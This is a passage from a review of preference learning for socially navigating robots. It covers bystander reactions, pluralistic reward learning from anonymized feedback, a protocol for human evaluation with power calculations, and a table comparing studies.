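A week later, the same participants imagined twelve possible reactions to each instance and rated them on a scale from −2 to 2. Moving aside and then stopping had the highest average, at 1.19, while carrying on as before had the lowest, at −1.43. People who feared for their safety tended to want the robot to slow down, while those who felt obstructed wanted it to move away, so an engineer who tests only one kind of encounter could easily reward the wrong reaction.

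In all 139 instances, participants suggested changing the robot's behaviour, never their own. Treating the 139 answers as independent, Zhou and colleagues report a probability of about 3 in 10⁴² that this happened by chance. If each of the twelve people is counted once, the probability is about 1 in 2,000. That is still strong evidence, but only about moments when the robot had already annoyed someone. *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023) also describes participants who expected robots to adapt to them, though the people who gave way to the delivery robot felt differently.

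### Whose expectations count

Zhou and colleagues' participants also disagreed with one another, so much that an average describes none of them very well. One reported only 2 instances, while two reported 18 each. One complained only about acceleration, while blocking made up more than 65% of two others' complaints.

One response is to learn several rewards and work out which one fits each new user. This is harder when nobody has recorded who gave which answer. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, proposed a method that can work without names:

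1. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. For every comparison, software subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the chosen one's.
3. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction, and its opposite, is treated as a possible preference.
4. A new user answers some queries, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict their answers.
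5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the weighted combination.

Kalra and colleagues tested this in simulation with artificial users, each with exactly one goal. In the hardest task, a robot arm in a kitchen could open a microwave, move a kettle, turn a knob or switch on a light. The table compares a single reward for all users with two versions of the method.

| Training data | New choices predicted | Preferred task completed |
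|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled into one reward | 55% | 0% |
| Answers without names | 72% | 5% |
| Answers with names | 78% | 66% |

Without names, the method predicted choices almost as well as with them, but the robot hardly ever did what its user wanted. An engineer who looked only at prediction accuracy would have missed this difference. The difference was smaller in some other tasks, and real users want more than one thing at once. For navigation, this is another reason to store a code with every answer, and a reason to test the robot's behaviour for each user.

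Even if a robot can be personalised perfectly, someone must still decide whom it should suit. The people who labelled its training data may be neither its users nor the bystanders it passes. FAPL's raters, for example, all came from robotics. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) relays reports from researchers that people unfamiliar with robots forgive fewer errors than roboticists, who forgive fewer than staff who handle robots every day. A reward learned from roboticists' answers could therefore be too lenient for a hospital corridor.

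Since bystanders' comfort should limit what users can ask for, researchers have to test with the people the robot will meet. *Look Further* recommends that future studies include children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who are largely missing from the evidence here. When bystanders disagree with each other, the engineer should look for behaviour that few of them find unacceptable, even if another policy has a slightly higher average rating.

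### A test protocol

Francis and colleagues regard ratings from people who experience the robot directly as the best measure of social behaviour. They also warn that such ratings are expensive and easy to distort. The following protocol applies their guidelines to a policy trained on demonstrations or comparisons:

1. Test in simulation first. Measure arrivals, collisions, timeouts, path length and clearance in scenes that played no part in training, and discard unsafe policies before anyone meets them.
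2. Choose strong baselines. One should be a conventional planner that an engineer has tuned to the same speed and average clearance as the new policy. If people still prefer the new policy, extra distance alone cannot be the reason. To test recognition, add a policy trained on another person's data.
3. Use moving people. Include head-on meetings, overtaking, crossings and a doorway, and give participants an errand of their own so that they are not just watching the robot.
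4. Recruit people who have not worked with the robot, and record how familiar they are with robots in general. Francis and colleagues describe robots that collided with visitors after a good record around their developers, who had probably learned without noticing to keep out of the way.
5. Hide which policy is driving from the participants and, where possible, from the person holding the stop button. Show both policies in the same scene, one after the other, and vary the order.
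6. Ask for a choice first, then a few ratings. Long questionnaires make answers less reliable. Answer options should fit the question, so "How safe was the robot's motion?" should have answers from "unsafe" to "safe" instead of degrees of agreement. Repeating a few encounters shows how consistent the answers are.
7. Report safety separately. Count collisions, emergency stops and interventions, and never average them with comfort.
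8. Show how the answers are spread. Ten ratings of 5 and ten of 1 have the same average as twenty ratings of 3, but they call for a different robot.

The session should be repeated after participants have lived with the robot for a few weeks, because people change how they behave around robots as they get used to them. They may become more comfortable with the robot, or less patient with it if it is always slightly in the way.

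Researchers could also test expectations directly by pausing a recording just before the robot turns and asking people which side it will take. People may rate a robot as pleasant but still be unable to predict what it will do, and a bystander who guesses wrong may step into its path. De Heuvel's thesis reports that a virtual-reality display of what influenced the robot's decisions improved people's understanding of its behaviour. Bystanders will not normally have such a display, so researchers should run this test without one.

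### How many people must prefer the new policy

Suppose 31 people, as many as in the study of virtual reality and video, each choose between the old policy and the new one. If there were no real preference, each choice would be like a coin toss, and a split of 22 to 9 or wider, in either direction, would occur 2.9% of the time. A split of 21 to 10 or wider would occur 7.1% of the time. At least 22 people must therefore prefer the new policy for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If three people have no preference and the researchers leave them out, at least 20 of the remaining 28 must prefer it.

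A sample of 31 people can easily miss a real preference. If 70% of bystanders prefer the new policy, there is only a 54% chance that at least 22 of the 31 participants choose it, the number needed for a significant result. With about 50 participants, the chance of a significant result rises to roughly 80%. In a study of ten people, like FAPL's, at least nine must agree for the result to be significant.

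Asking each person more often does not replace recruiting more people. Suppose the 31 participants each compare the policies in five scenes, and 19 always choose the new policy while 12 always choose the old one, so the new policy gets 95 of 155 choices. The probability of such a lopsided result by chance is about 0.6% if the researchers treat the choices as independent, but 28% if they count each person once. The extra scenes do show that the 12 people consistently prefer the old policy, so a setting they can adjust would serve them better than evidence of a larger majority for the new one.

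The same study provides little evidence about safety. Each policy drives the robot 155 times, and even if the robot never hits anybody, the policy's true collision rate could still be almost 2%. Only much longer testing, most of it in simulation and under supervision, can show that collisions are rare enough.

### The main studies compared

| Study | Reproduces the demonstration | Predicts held-out choices | Improves clearance or smoothness | People rate it higher | Teacher recognises own preference |
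|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND, Karnan and colleagues | Yes, on held-out recordings | No reward model | Not measured | Yes: 14 people, weak baseline | Not tested |
| Virtual-reality demonstrations, de Heuvel and colleagues | Yes, in plotted examples | No reward model | More distance than two planners | Yes: 24 people, fixed order | Partly: 4.3 out of 5, but no comparison with another person's policy |
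| D-REX, *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* | Yes, but the demonstration was scripted | No human choices | Yes, through an engineered distance penalty | No human judges | Impossible: no human teacher |
| FAPL, Wang and colleagues | Not a goal | Not reported | Less time close to people in simulation | Probably: 10 people, no significance test | Not tested |
| Comparisons with a baseline reward, Marta and colleagues | No demonstrations | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | None in the abstract; people supplied training data | None in the abstract |
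| CHOP | Not a goal | Yes, 83% on held-out recordings | More clearance on recordings and a real robot | Not measured | Not tested |
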